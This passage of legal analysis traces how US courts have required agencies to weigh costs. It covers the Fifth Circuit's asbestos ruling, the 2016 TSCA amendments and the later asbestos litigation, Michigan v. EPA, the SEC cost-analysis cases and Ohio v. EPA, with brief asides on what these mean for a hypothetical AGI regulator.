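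The Fifth Circuit rejected EPA's reliance on unquantified benefits. It held that such benefits may "tip the balance in close cases", but that an agency cannot use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost. They are meant for effects that an agency still cannot measure after its best attempt, and EPA could easily have extended its calculation past 2000. The court therefore objected mainly to EPA's treatment of benefits it could have counted. Courts applying other statutes have since given agencies more leeway where nobody could produce a number.

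EPA also changed its evidence after the hearings closed, when it estimated workers' exposure during repair and disposal from data on similar tasks. The companies never had a chance to question these "analogous exposure" estimates, which raised the rule's total benefits by more than a third. For gaskets, they raised the discounted lives saved from 6.68 to 32.24.

### The cost of each life

The judges calculated the cost per life by dividing the cost of banning a product by the number of lives EPA expected the ban to save. For asbestos pipe, the estimated cost was $128 million to $227 million, depending on the assumed price of substitutes. Divided by the three lives EPA expected to save, that is about $43 million to $76 million per life.

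| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Cement pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | $207–263 million | 32 (discounted) | $6–8 million |

Saving 0.32 lives is a statistical estimate that means roughly a one-in-three chance of preventing a single death. The court put the highest cost at $74 million per life, which is the $23.7 million cost of banning asbestos shingles divided by 0.32. However, the range it gave for shingles goes up to $106 million per life.

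The judges said it was not their job to decide how much a life is worth, but they concluded that EPA had "basically ignored the cost side" of the statute. They added in a footnote that, over 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The judges were less critical of the ban on asbestos brakes. They called EPA's work there its "most impressive", with more than 102 discounted lives saved at a comparatively low cost, and were tempted to uphold that part of the ban. They cancelled it because EPA had studied neither the substitutes nor the milder options. They also rejected some of the industry's arguments, ruling that EPA could treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. It could also ban future uses and products that had already left the American market, and that part of the ban survived.

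### Was it the statute, the court or EPA?

Many people at EPA, in Congress and in environmental groups blamed the statute. They reasoned that if ten years of work could not justify banning asbestos, EPA could not ban anything. The wording gives them some support, because Congress wrote "least burdensome" into section 6. The senator who sponsored the phrase said he did not want EPA to impose one control where a milder one would work, and EPA accepted in its brief that a ban was proper only if nothing else would deal with the risk.

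The court imposed a step-by-step procedure that the statute did not explicitly require. The judges inferred it partly from the order of the measures listed in the statute, which they took to run from most to least burdensome. The list does not quite fit that reading, because warning labels and record-keeping come third and fourth, before a power to prohibit any method of commercial use, which would usually burden a company far more than a label.

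The court can be faulted for how much it demanded of EPA. The judges said that Congress had not required an "exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis", and cited their own ruling of a year earlier that an agency need not rely strictly on numbers. But they then required EPA to assess the costs and benefits of every option. They also took the stricter view of the substantial evidence test. The court left EPA's main scientific conclusions about asbestos alone, so an asbestos researcher was mistaken in telling a newspaper at the time that the ruling "flies in the face of scientific reason".

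Rothschild puts most of the blame on the government. According to her archival research, EPA fought for a long time with the White House budget office, which thought OSHA should deal with asbestos, and refused to quantify all the harms or put money values on the benefits. She argues that EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

This argument is persuasive for brakes, where the ban would have saved many lives and the court nearly told EPA how to win. It is weaker for the most expensive bans. Even if the pipe ban had kept saving lives at the same rate for 39 years instead of 13, at no further cost, it would still have cost $14 million to $25 million per life saved. EPA would also have had to examine milder options, however good its numbers were. EPA probably lost the brake ban through its own choices, but several of the smaller bans would probably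 have failed anyway under the statute as this court read it.

The court sent the rule back to EPA with instructions, so the agency could have tried again. It did not reissue the ban, and for the next quarter century it did not use section 6 to ban any other existing chemical.

### What Congress changed in 2016

States filled part of the gap, and by the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. Manufacturers who had to satisfy the strictest of these laws began asking for uniform federal rules, which gave Republicans a reason to negotiate. Democrats believed that cost-benefit analysis had doomed the asbestos ban, so their priority was to remove that analysis from the decision about risk. In return, they let federal law override more of the states' chemical rules.

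The amended TSCA separates two decisions that the old law had combined. EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors." If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it enough to eliminate the unreasonable risk, and it considers costs when choosing which restrictions to use.

| | TSCA before 2016 | TSCA since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
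| Must EPA review existing chemicals? | No | Yes, with deadlines |
| Does cost affect whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| How strict should the rule be? | Adequate protection by the least burdensome means | Strict enough to remove the unreasonable risk |
| Which alternatives must EPA cost? | Every milder option, as the Fifth Circuit read the law | At least one main alternative |
| Must EPA consider substitutes? | Yes | Yes, including whether feasible ones will be available when a ban starts |
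| What standard do courts apply? | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

Congress removed the phrase that had hurt EPA's case the most in 1991. It kept the demanding standard of evidence and required EPA to use the best available science. Rothschild thinks the Democrats fixed the wrong problem, because any method of deciding when to regulate requires much the same information about harm that EPA failed to produce for asbestos.

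### The second asbestos ban

In March 2024 EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The rule covers replacement brakes, oilfield brake blocks, several kinds of gasket, and diaphragms that some factories use to make chlorine, with deadlines ranging from months to years. It does not address asbestos already in older buildings.

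Chemical industry associations sued because they thought the ban went too far, while the steelworkers' union and a coalition of health groups, doctors and firefighters thought it did not go far enough and sued as well. A judicial panel sent all the cases, combined as *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, to the Fifth Circuit.

In 2025, under a new administration, EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, a process it expected to take up to 30 months, the National Law Review reported. EPA dropped its plan to reconsider the rule that July. In May 2026, the industry groups dropped their challenge to EPA's risk evaluation because companies were already complying with the requirement at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

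In September 2026, while the asbestos case was pending, a different panel of the same court struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. EPA had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 only under strict controls, including an eight-hour average limit of 2 parts per million in workplace air, compared with OSHA's limit of 25. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes the court's main objections. The court objected that EPA had made one finding of risk for the whole chemical instead of judging each use separately, had assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment, and had not shown that the risks it found called for such severe restrictions.

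*East Fork* was the first challenge to a rule that the 2016 amendments required, and it suggests that deleting "least burdensome" has not made the Fifth Circuit much easier to satisfy. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) points out that the judges again treated substantial evidence as stricter than ordinary review. But the outcome may also partly reflect EPA's conduct, since a court is more likely to reject an argument that the agency has abandoned. By the time of the hearing in June 2025, EPA had stopped defending some of its own policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

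The court did not apply this scrutiny to the asbestos rule because no challenger proved standing to sue. Standing in a federal court requires a real or imminent injury that the court can remedy. EPA had not raised the issue, but a few days before the hearing on 1 June 2026 the judges told the parties to be ready to discuss it. The challengers then submitted late evidence. EPA opposed at least one such filing, according to a motion by the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the health groups.

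On 19 November 2026, in the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the judges dismissed every challenge. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains how each group failed:

- The industry associations gave standing a single sentence and did not prove which companies were their members when they sued. Olin, a chemical company that the rule directly regulates, had withdrawn in May.
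- The steelworkers' union raised the matter only in a footnote, and did not name one exposed member.
- The health groups and firefighters filed evidence on time, but the court found it inadequate. The firefighters cited data showing that their profession has twice the usual rate of mesothelioma. The judges called their claim of increased risk too conjectural.

The industry groups and the union could have avoided some of these mistakes with better paperwork. The firefighters had a more basic problem. They complained of a danger that a stricter rule might have reduced, and the court did not accept that danger as an injury. People who think a rule is too weak often face this problem because they can point only to a risk, while a regulated company can usually point to the cost of obeying the rule.

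The 2024 ban therefore remains in force as EPA wrote it, and EPA has announced no plan to reconsider it. TSCA allows only 60 days to challenge a new rule in court, so the existing challengers can do little except seek a rehearing or appeal to the Supreme Court. No court has ruled on whether EPA's evidence justified the ban. The Fifth Circuit described the methylene chloride rule as "similar" but declined to discuss what *East Fork* would mean for future cases.

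## When must an agency weigh costs, and must it use money?

EPA had to weigh the cost of its asbestos ban because the 1976 chemicals law required it. Other safety statutes often don't mention cost in the provision on when an agency should act, so judges must infer what Congress wanted from the rest of the wording. The Supreme Court has given four different answers under four differently worded provisions, in the Cotton Dust case (1981), *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) and *Michigan v. EPA* (2015).

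| Case | What Congress told the agency to do | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton Dust | Protect workers' health "to the extent feasible" | OSHA does not weigh it against benefits, but the industry must be able to bear it |
| Whitman | Set air standards "requisite to protect the public health" | EPA may not consider it |
| Entergy | Require "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | EPA may weigh it |
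| Michigan | Regulate power plants if "appropriate and necessary" | EPA must consider it |

### From "feasible" to "best"

Breathing cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung. One study that OSHA considered estimated that one in twelve current and former cotton mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease. When OSHA limited the dust in 1978, textile companies argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between the rule's costs and its benefits. Justice Stevens left open whether OSHA had to do this in the Benzene case.

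Justice Brennan, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, rejected the argument. He read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and reasoned that Congress, by choosing that word, had already decided how to balance costs and benefits. It had put workers' health above everything except the limits of what an industry can achieve, so OSHA could not strike a different balance. Brennan added that Congress usually says so when it wants an agency to compare costs with benefits, as it did for flood-control projects in 1936.

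Under a feasibility test, cost matters only as an upper limit. Packard explains in *Michigan* (2016) that the agency asks whether the technology exists and whether the expense would be prohibitive, but never weighs the expense against the benefit. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it could therefore impose a rule costing $50 million per life saved on an industry that can afford it, but could not impose one costing $1 million per life saved on an industry that the rule would ruin.

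In *Whitman*, companies and states challenged new air-quality standards for ozone and fine particles. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set these standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that this language does not allow EPA to consider cost. Congress had expressly allowed EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, so he would not assume that it had implied the same permission here. Justice Breyer agreed with the result but wrote that EPA need not remove every risk, to the point of "hurtling industry over the brink of ruin". States can consider cost later, when they choose how to meet the standards.

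*Entergy* concerned power plants that kill fish when they draw in river water for cooling. Refitting every existing plant with a system that reuses its water would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the measures EPA chose, and would have saved somewhat more fish. An environmental group argued that "best technology" barred EPA from rejecting the more protective system because of its cost. Scalia, again writing for the Court, answered that "best" can also describe the technology that achieves a result most efficiently, and that Congress, by not mentioning cost, had let EPA decide whether to weigh it.

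The decision still stands, but the Court reached it by deferring to EPA's reading under *Chevron*, and judges would not defer that way in a new case.

### The mercury rule

Coal-fired power plants release mercury, which builds up in fish and can harm the developing brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. In 1990 Congress required EPA to automatically regulate most large sources of mercury and other toxic air pollutants. It made an exception for power plants because a new acid rain programme might reduce their emissions anyway. EPA had to study the remaining danger and regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

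The study, finished in 1998, found that these emissions from coal plants were on course to rise by as much as 30 percent over the next decade. EPA also estimated that 7 percent of women of childbearing age were exposed to more mercury than was safe. It made the required finding in 2000, tried to revoke it under the next president, and lost in court. In 2012 it reaffirmed the finding and set emission limits. It reasoned that regulation was appropriate because the emissions threatened health and equipment existed to reduce them, and necessary because other rules had not removed the threat. EPA said that cost was irrelevant to this decision.

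It did estimate the costs and benefits in a separate document, because a presidential order requires one for every major rule:

| EPA's estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Direct benefits that EPA could price | $4–6 million |
| All benefits that EPA could price, including side benefits | $37–90 billion |

The direct benefits look tiny because EPA could put a dollar value on only one of them, preventing IQ loss in children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught by the family. The side benefits, which lawyers call ancillary benefits or co-benefits, came from reducing pollutants that the toxics programme does not cover. Equipment that removes toxic pollutants also removes soot and sulphur dioxide, and EPA expected the rule to prevent up to 11,000 early deaths a year.

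### Scalia and Kagan

Twenty-three states and several industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that EPA could not treat cost as irrelevant. Scalia's opinion rests mainly on the word "appropriate", which he read to include every relevant factor. He wrote that it would not be rational to impose "billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefit.

He used "cost" to mean any disadvantage, including harm to health. This exposed a weakness in EPA's position, because the government's lawyer had conceded that, on EPA's reading, regulation would be "appropriate" even if the pollution controls harmed people's health more than the pollution did.

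Scalia also relied on a neighbouring provision, which required EPA to study mercury emissions, including their environmental effects and the cost of controls. EPA had cited this provision as evidence that Congress cared about environmental effects, but gave no reason for ignoring its reference to cost.

EPA's best defence was that it would consider cost later, when it decided how strict the limits should be. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about cost because one plans to think about it when choosing the sound system. The comparison fits the Act because, once EPA decided to regulate, it had to set minimum limits based on what the cleanest 12 percent of plants already achieved. It could weigh cost directly only when it considered stricter limits.

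Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that a rule made without any thought of cost would be unreasonable, but argued that EPA had considered cost. The minimum limits were levels that profit-seeking companies had already reached, so at least some plants could afford them. EPA had also sorted plants by fuel and technology, so that each had to match only similar plants. It set looser limits for islands such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, where operators have little choice of fuel, let companies average emissions across the units at one site, and rejected nearly all limits stricter than the minimum as too expensive. She added that EPA could not have estimated the cost accurately in 2000 because it had not yet decided what the limits would be.

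Scalia replied that the cleanest plants might have been obeying other regulations rather than watching their costs. More importantly, making a rule cheaper does not ensure that it is worth having. If regulation brought $5 million in benefits, cutting its cost from $11 billion to $10 billion would not make it appropriate. The Court also could not uphold EPA's finding on Kagan's grounds, because EPA had not defended it on those grounds.

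Kagan's account of what EPA did over those twelve years is convincing, and the agency clearly took cost into account when it wrote the final rule. But Scalia was right that none of the later steps would necessarily have stopped a rule whose cost was far out of proportion to its benefits. EPA could easily have avoided the problem in 2012, when it had the estimates but chose to call them irrelevant.

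### Must the agency use money?

Scalia declined to require a formal analysis in which "each advantage and disadvantage is assigned a monetary value". He left it to EPA to decide, within reasonable limits, "how to account for cost". An agency in EPA's position may therefore describe a benefit in words and explain why it is worth the expense. That freedom would help an AGI authority, which could probably estimate how much delaying a release would cost a company but could not easily put a dollar value on a catastrophe that the delay might prevent.

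Packard warns agencies against relying too heavily on this concession. Considering cost can mean choosing the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal, but Scalia criticised EPA for refusing to ask whether the costs "outweighed the benefits". Packard therefore advises a cautious agency to compare costs and benefits at least informally. Benjamin Franklin described such a method in 1772, in which a person lists the arguments for and against in two columns, estimates the weight of each, and sees which side is heavier.

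The Court also left open whether EPA could count side benefits when deciding if regulation was appropriate. The answer could determine the result:

- With direct priced benefits alone, the mercury rule's costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times its benefits.
- With side benefits included, its benefits were about four to nine times its costs.

The justices did not need to decide whether side benefits count, because EPA had said that its finding did not depend on them. A 2015 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Michigan v. EPA*, raised the possibility that courts could exclude side benefits while still counting side harms, since Scalia had defined cost so broadly. That would be hard to defend, because if deaths from asbestos substitutes count against a ban, as the Fifth Circuit held, deaths that a rule prevents as a side effect should count in its favour.

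### Three more answers from EPA

In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit, which left the mercury limits in force while EPA reconsidered. EPA's *Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*, an official history of the rule, reports that annual mercury emissions from power plants had fallen 86 percent by 2017, to about 4 tons. It attributes the drop to both the limits and wider changes in the power industry.

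EPA then considered the cost of the 2012 rule three times, under three presidents:

- In 2016 it found the cost reasonable, mainly because compliance would take only a few percent of the industry's revenue. As a second ground, it cited the formal analysis with its side benefits.
- In 2020 it reversed itself. It compared the cost mainly with the direct benefits it could price and gave the side benefits little weight, but it left the limits in place.
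- In 2023 it restored the finding. It gave weight to the harms of mercury that it could not price, and concluded that the rule had cost much less than the 2012 estimate.

These reversals show that *Michigan* settles little once an agency agrees to consider cost. The agency's answer depended largely on what it compared with the $9.6 billion.

In 2024 EPA tightened some of the limits and cited *Michigan* to support considering cost (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). In February 2026 it repealed those changes and cited *Michigan* again. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), the repeal rule, interprets the case broadly to mean that, unless a statute provides otherwise, a word such as "necessary" directs an agency to assess cost relative to the expected benefits. EPA argued that the stricter limit on toxic metals cost far more per ton of pollution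 than the agency had accepted in the past, and that the 2012 limits had already reduced the highest lifetime cancer risk from any coal plant to 0.3 in a million. It expected the repeal to save $670 million over ten years.

The repeal did not reopen the 2023 finding, so EPA's official position as of December 2026 is still that regulating these plants is appropriate and necessary. The 2012 limits also remain the basic standard. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, has challenged the repeal in court.

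### Financial regulators face a stricter test

Congress was more specific with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. When the SEC makes certain rules, it must consider whether they protect investors and whether they "will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation." Courts have held that this requires the SEC to estimate a rule's economic effects as well as it can.

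The leading case is *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The SEC had adopted a rule that let shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot if they had held at least 3 percent of its voting shares for three years. Business groups objected that boards would spend heavily to defeat those candidates, and one commenter estimated that recent contests at large companies had cost $4 million to $14 million each. The SEC replied that boards might choose to spend less, but offered no estimate of its own.

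The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. The judges held that the SEC should have quantified these costs or explained why it could not. They also found that the agency had relied on two unpersuasive studies as evidence of the rule's main benefit and had played down contrary evidence.

The Fifth Circuit took a similar approach in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a case about buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. Some critics suspect executives of using buybacks to raise the share price and, with it, their own pay. The SEC required companies to disclose their daily purchases and explain the reasons for them. It said it could not quantify many of the rule's economic effects. The challengers had suggested data and methods that might have helped, and the court held that the SEC had to try them or explain why they would not work. The court also held that the SEC had not shown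 improper buybacks to be a genuine problem. It gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule, refused its request for more time, and cancelled the rule that December.

Even these courts did not require a dollar figure for every effect. They would have accepted a well-supported explanation of why the SEC could not produce a number, and the D.C. Circuit has since been more forgiving towards financial regulators on this point. But the SEC could not just assert that an effect was unmeasurable when its opponents had proposed a way to measure it. If Congress told an AGI authority to consider competition or innovation, companies would probably cite these cases when challenging the authority.

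### Is there now a general duty to consider cost?

Lawyers disagree about whether *Michigan* interpreted one phrase in the Clean Air Act or created a presumption that every agency must consider cost unless Congress says otherwise.

Before 2015, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, an agency could usually choose whether to consider cost if its statute was silent or ambiguous. *Michigan* may have reversed this. Scalia called cost "a centrally relevant factor when deciding whether to regulate" and wrote that reasonable regulation "ordinarily" requires attention to advantages and disadvantages. Neither statement depends on the wording of the Clean Air Act. Courts could therefore treat cost as an "important aspect of the problem" under *State Farm*, which would make almost any rule that ignored it arbitrary. The comment warned that this would especially hurt health and environmental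 rules, because the price of equipment is much easier to calculate than the value of avoiding illness decades later.

Packard also sees a presumption in favour of considering cost, but describes *Michigan* as a narrow case about statutory wording. In 2016 a federal trial judge applied *Michigan* well outside environmental law, cancelling the government's decision to treat the insurer MetLife as a threat to the financial system.

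Kagan's dissent is some of the best evidence for the presumption. She wrote that, without a contrary sign from Congress, an agency "must take costs into account in some manner before imposing significant regulatory burdens". Her disagreement with Scalia was about when EPA had to do so. All nine justices therefore accepted that regulators should normally pay some attention to cost. But Scalia wrote that "appropriate and necessary" would not include cost in every setting, and he preserved *Whitman*. Together, the two opinions support a modest presumption. If a statute doesn't mention cost, an agency takes a serious risk by ignoring it, but a rough comparison may be enough, and Congress can remove the duty by telling the agency to consider only health or safety.

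In April 2025 a presidential memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, told agencies to check their existing rules against a list of Supreme Court decisions that included *Michigan*. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025), interprets *Michigan* as requiring agencies to repeal any rule whose public benefits do not justify its costs. But Scalia was interpreting the word "appropriate" in one statute when he wrote that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". Applied to all agencies, the White House's interpretation conflicts with Cotton Dust and *Whitman*, which the Court has never overruled.

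The D.C. Circuit took a narrower view in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (June 2026), when it upheld a stricter air-quality standard for soot. Industry groups, states and eventually the Department of Justice, representing EPA under a new president, had argued that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to revise the old standard. The challengers noted that the provision on revisions uses the word "appropriate", as did the one in *Michigan*. Judge Ginsburg answered that Congress had tied the word to a standard based on health alone, so that *Michigan* "reinforces rather than undermines" *Whitman*. Ginsburg had also written the *Business Roundtable* opinion, which cancelled a rule because the SEC had assessed its costs badly, but the two cases differed in what Congress had told each agency to consider.

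Kentucky, West Virginia and 23 other states asked the Supreme Court to review the soot decision. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that a reasonable decision-maker must consider cost unless the statute says otherwise. It also argues that *Whitman* governs only the level of a standard, not the decision to revise it ahead of schedule. On that view, an agency that must ignore cost when it sets a limit could still have to consider it before deciding to tighten one.

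## What did Ohio v. EPA add in 2024?

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices suspended a federal programme against smog because EPA had probably failed to answer one objection to its cost calculation. EPA had calculated costs in great detail, whereas in *Michigan*, nine years earlier, it lost because it had refused to consider cost.

### One plan for 23 states

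Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, forms when sunlight acts on pollutants such as the nitrogen oxides from power plants and factories. It aggravates asthma and can shorten lives. Wind carries it across state borders, so the Clean Air Act requires each state's air-quality plan to prohibit emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet the national standard. If a state's plan falls short, EPA must reject it and write a federal one.

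EPA tightened the ozone standard from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015, so the states had to submit new plans. Of the 23 states in this dispute, two submitted nothing and 21 proposed no further emissions cuts. Those 21 argued that they were not causing the ozone problems downwind, or that they had no cost-effective measures left to take. In 2022 EPA proposed to reject their plans. Before finalizing the rejections, it also proposed a single federal replacement, the Good Neighbor Plan. It signed the final version in March 2023.

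EPA used cost to decide how much of a state's pollution was "significant". It listed the available controls and estimated each one's cost per ton of nitrogen oxides removed, and how much emissions and downwind ozone would fall if the covered states adopted it. It then looked for what it called the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending achieves very little further reduction, and set its limits as if every plant had adopted the controls up to that cost. The threshold for power plants was $1,800 per ton in the early years and $11,000 later, which is enough to pay for new equipment. For other industries, it was $7,500 per ton.

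### Why the number of states might matter

An invented example shows how the knee could move. Suppose a plan covers two groups of states, and power plants in group A are old with few pollution controls, while those in group B already have most of the modern equipment. Each measure costs the same in both groups, but installing new equipment does much more good in group A.

| Measure | Cost to each group | Ozone cut from A | Ozone cut from B | Cost per ppb, both groups | Cost per ppb, B alone |
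|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing equipment fully | $50 million | 0.5 ppb | 0.5 ppb | $100 million | $100 million |
| Install new equipment | $100 million | 0.9 ppb | 0.1 ppb | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Rebuild the boilers | $200 million | 0.05 ppb | 0.05 ppb | $4 billion | $4 billion |

With both groups in the plan, the regulator would probably require new equipment but not new boilers, which cost twenty times as much per ppb. If group A leaves, new equipment costs ten times as much per ppb as running the existing equipment, and the regulator might no longer think the new equipment is worthwhile.

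In the real case, 12 of the 23 states did leave the plan. EPA can impose a federal plan only where it has rejected a state's own plan. States and companies challenged the rejections in regional appeals courts, and one court after another suspended the rejections. The 12 states that left accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions EPA had meant to address. EPA kept the same limits for the other 11.

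Ohio, Indiana, West Virginia and various companies and trade associations asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend what remained of the plan. When the court refused, they went to the Supreme Court.

### The unanswered comment

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, began with the public comments on EPA's 2022 proposal. Some commenters had warned that EPA's rejections of the state plans were legally weak. Two industry groups added that if EPA ended up treating those plans differently, it would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution".

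EPA's final rule contained a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a rule in force if a court strikes down part of it. EPA justified the clause by citing public health benefits and companies' need to plan ahead. Gorsuch replied that the clause showed only that EPA knew about the problem, and "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA had not explained why controls chosen for 23 states would still be cost-effective for fewer. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say with certainty that the same analysis would give the same result for a single state. The majority concluded that EPA had probably failed the *State Farm* test by ignoring an "important aspect of the problem".

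Under the Clean Air Act, challengers can raise an objection in court only if someone made it to EPA with "reasonable specificity", and the government argued that nobody had made this one. Gorsuch answered that EPA only needed notice of the objection's substance. A challenger can also rely on a comment that someone else filed, as noted in a Federalist Society commentary that calls the commenters' warnings "prophetic".

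EPA published a fuller explanation after the hearing, but the majority held that it came too late to count.

### Barrett's dissent

Justice Barrett, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, thought commenters had barely raised the objection. The majority relied mainly on one sentence from the Air Stewardship Coalition, in a passage complaining that EPA had proposed the federal plan before finishing its review of the state plans. The sentence did not mention states dropping out later or cost thresholds changing. EPA had answered the complaint about timing in its nearly 1,100-page response to comments.

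She also argued that the number of states probably made no difference. EPA appeared to have set its limits from nationwide data on what each control costs and achieves. For example, it estimated that power plants could fully run one common type of equipment for about $1,600 per ton, a figure that did not depend on which states were in the plan. EPA had also refused some commenters' requests to use data from the covered states alone. In her reading, EPA modelled the effects downwind mainly to check that it was not requiring more than necessary. A plan that passed this check with 23 states would also pass with 11, because fewer states would be cutting less pollution.

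On this account, the regulator in the invented example would require new equipment because it is affordable per ton at a typical American plant, so Group A's departure would not change the requirement.

Barrett added that the Clean Air Act lets a court cancel a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without it. The majority declined to consider this point because the government had not argued it. She replied that the challengers' theory had taken shape only at the hearing, and that EPA had less than two weeks to answer several highly technical applications. The majority opinion, as first released, mistakenly referred to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue.

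Barrett is more persuasive about the comment, and the evidence on power plants mostly supports her. Her case is weaker for the other industries, where she conceded that EPA's method was "more complicated". The majority also found a passage where EPA called improvements in downwind air a "central component" of choosing the cost level. Barrett wrote only that the method "appears" not to depend on the number of states, and she had to reconstruct the method from several documents, though EPA could have explained it in a few paragraphs of the final rule.

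### The test for suspending a rule

The case reached the Supreme Court as a request for a stay, an order that suspends a rule while the courts decide whether it is lawful. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a court considering such a request asks:

- whether the challenger is likely to win in the end;
- whether the challenger will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
- whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties; and
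- where the public interest lies.

The majority thought both sides had strong arguments about harm. EPA pointed to cleaner air downwind. The states claimed an interest in governing their own industries and feared being at a disadvantage to neighbouring states that had escaped the plan. The challengers also said that compliance during the lawsuit would cost "hundreds of millions[,] if not billions of dollars", which companies could not recover even if they won. Gorsuch wrote that the decision therefore depended on which side was likely to win the lawsuit.

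The law firm Sidley, which has represented industry groups in this litigation, interprets the ruling more broadly. Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* says the ruling established that nonrecoverable compliance costs are an irreparable harm that can justify a stay. The majority only listed these costs among the challengers' strong arguments and did not announce such a principle. If courts adopt Sidley's interpretation, regulated companies will nearly always be able to show irreparable harm, because almost every safety rule imposes costs they cannot recover.

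### Who spoke for the people downwind?

Critics object that the justices gave almost no weight to the people the plan would have protected. Morales, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, counts one sentence on the plan's benefits in the majority's discussion of harms, and four on the challengers' side. He argues that courts should consider the public interest separately from the government's, as lower courts often do. When the Sixth Circuit considered a stay of a COVID-19 vaccination rule, for example, it weighed an estimate that the rule would save more than 6,500 workers' lives in six months.

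Morales cites estimates that the Good Neighbor Plan would prevent about 1,300 deaths and more than a million asthma attacks a year. EPA put the costs in 2026 at about $570 million and the benefits at $4.3 billion to $15 billion. Harvard EELP's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* adds that the majority ignored the timing of the costs. In the early years, power plants mostly had to run equipment they already owned, and other industries had until 2026 or later to comply.

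The estimates of lives saved are for a plan covering all 23 states. If the deaths avoided fell in proportion to emissions when the 12 states left, the remaining plan would have prevented fewer than 400 deaths a year. That is still many deaths for a suspension that could last several years.

The majority reasoned that the harms were serious on both sides, so it had to decide based on who was legally right. The challenging states also argued that the public has an interest in the correct application of the law and in reliable electricity. Morales dismisses the risk of blackouts as unsubstantiated, but accepts that a court would probably suspend a clearly unlawful rule even if its benefits were enormous.

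This answer is convincing when a rule is clearly unlawful, but less so here, because four justices thought the plan would probably survive and the majority objected only to a missing explanation. Courts should give more weight to the consequences of a mistaken stay when the legal question is closer.

### An explanation, not a number

Under the majority opinion, EPA had to explain why it believed the rule would still bring cost-effective improvements with only some of the states taking part. But Gorsuch wrote in a footnote that EPA "did not need to address every possible permutation". A clear statement that the limits depended on the price of equipment, with supporting evidence, might well have been enough. The Court did not hold that the limits themselves were unreasonable.

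The duty to answer significant comments is much older than this case. Barrett cited a long-standing rule that an agency may ignore comments that are "purely speculative" and disclose no factual basis. After *Ohio*, relying on that rule is risky, since a single vague sentence helped to suspend a national programme before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Agencies are safer answering every comment that challenges an assumption behind a rule, even if the rule becomes longer and takes more time to write. Companies now have a reason to challenge such assumptions early, and Sidley told its readers that the case "proves the value" of doing so.

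An agency also needs to give reasons for a severability clause. Suppose an AGI authority limited the size of training runs at six companies, expecting a shared limit to stop them from racing each other. If a court then exempted two, the other four could argue that the limit no longer served its purpose. The authority would need to have explained in the original rule why limiting only four companies would still reduce the danger.

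### What happened next

In June 2025, the Fifth Circuit cancelled part of another EPA rule for the same kind of failure. Congress requires fuel-economy tests to give results comparable to those from 1975, so EPA needed a conversion factor for a new test fuel containing ethanol. It chose 0.81, based on ten vehicles. Commenters submitted extensive analysis suggesting that the right figure for modern engines was close to 1.0, which would have made the standards about half a percent less strict. EPA answered in two paragraphs, and Judge Smith (2025), in *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, called the result "unreasonable and unreasonably explained". The case against EPA was stronger than in *Ohio* because these commenters had raised the precise issue in detail.

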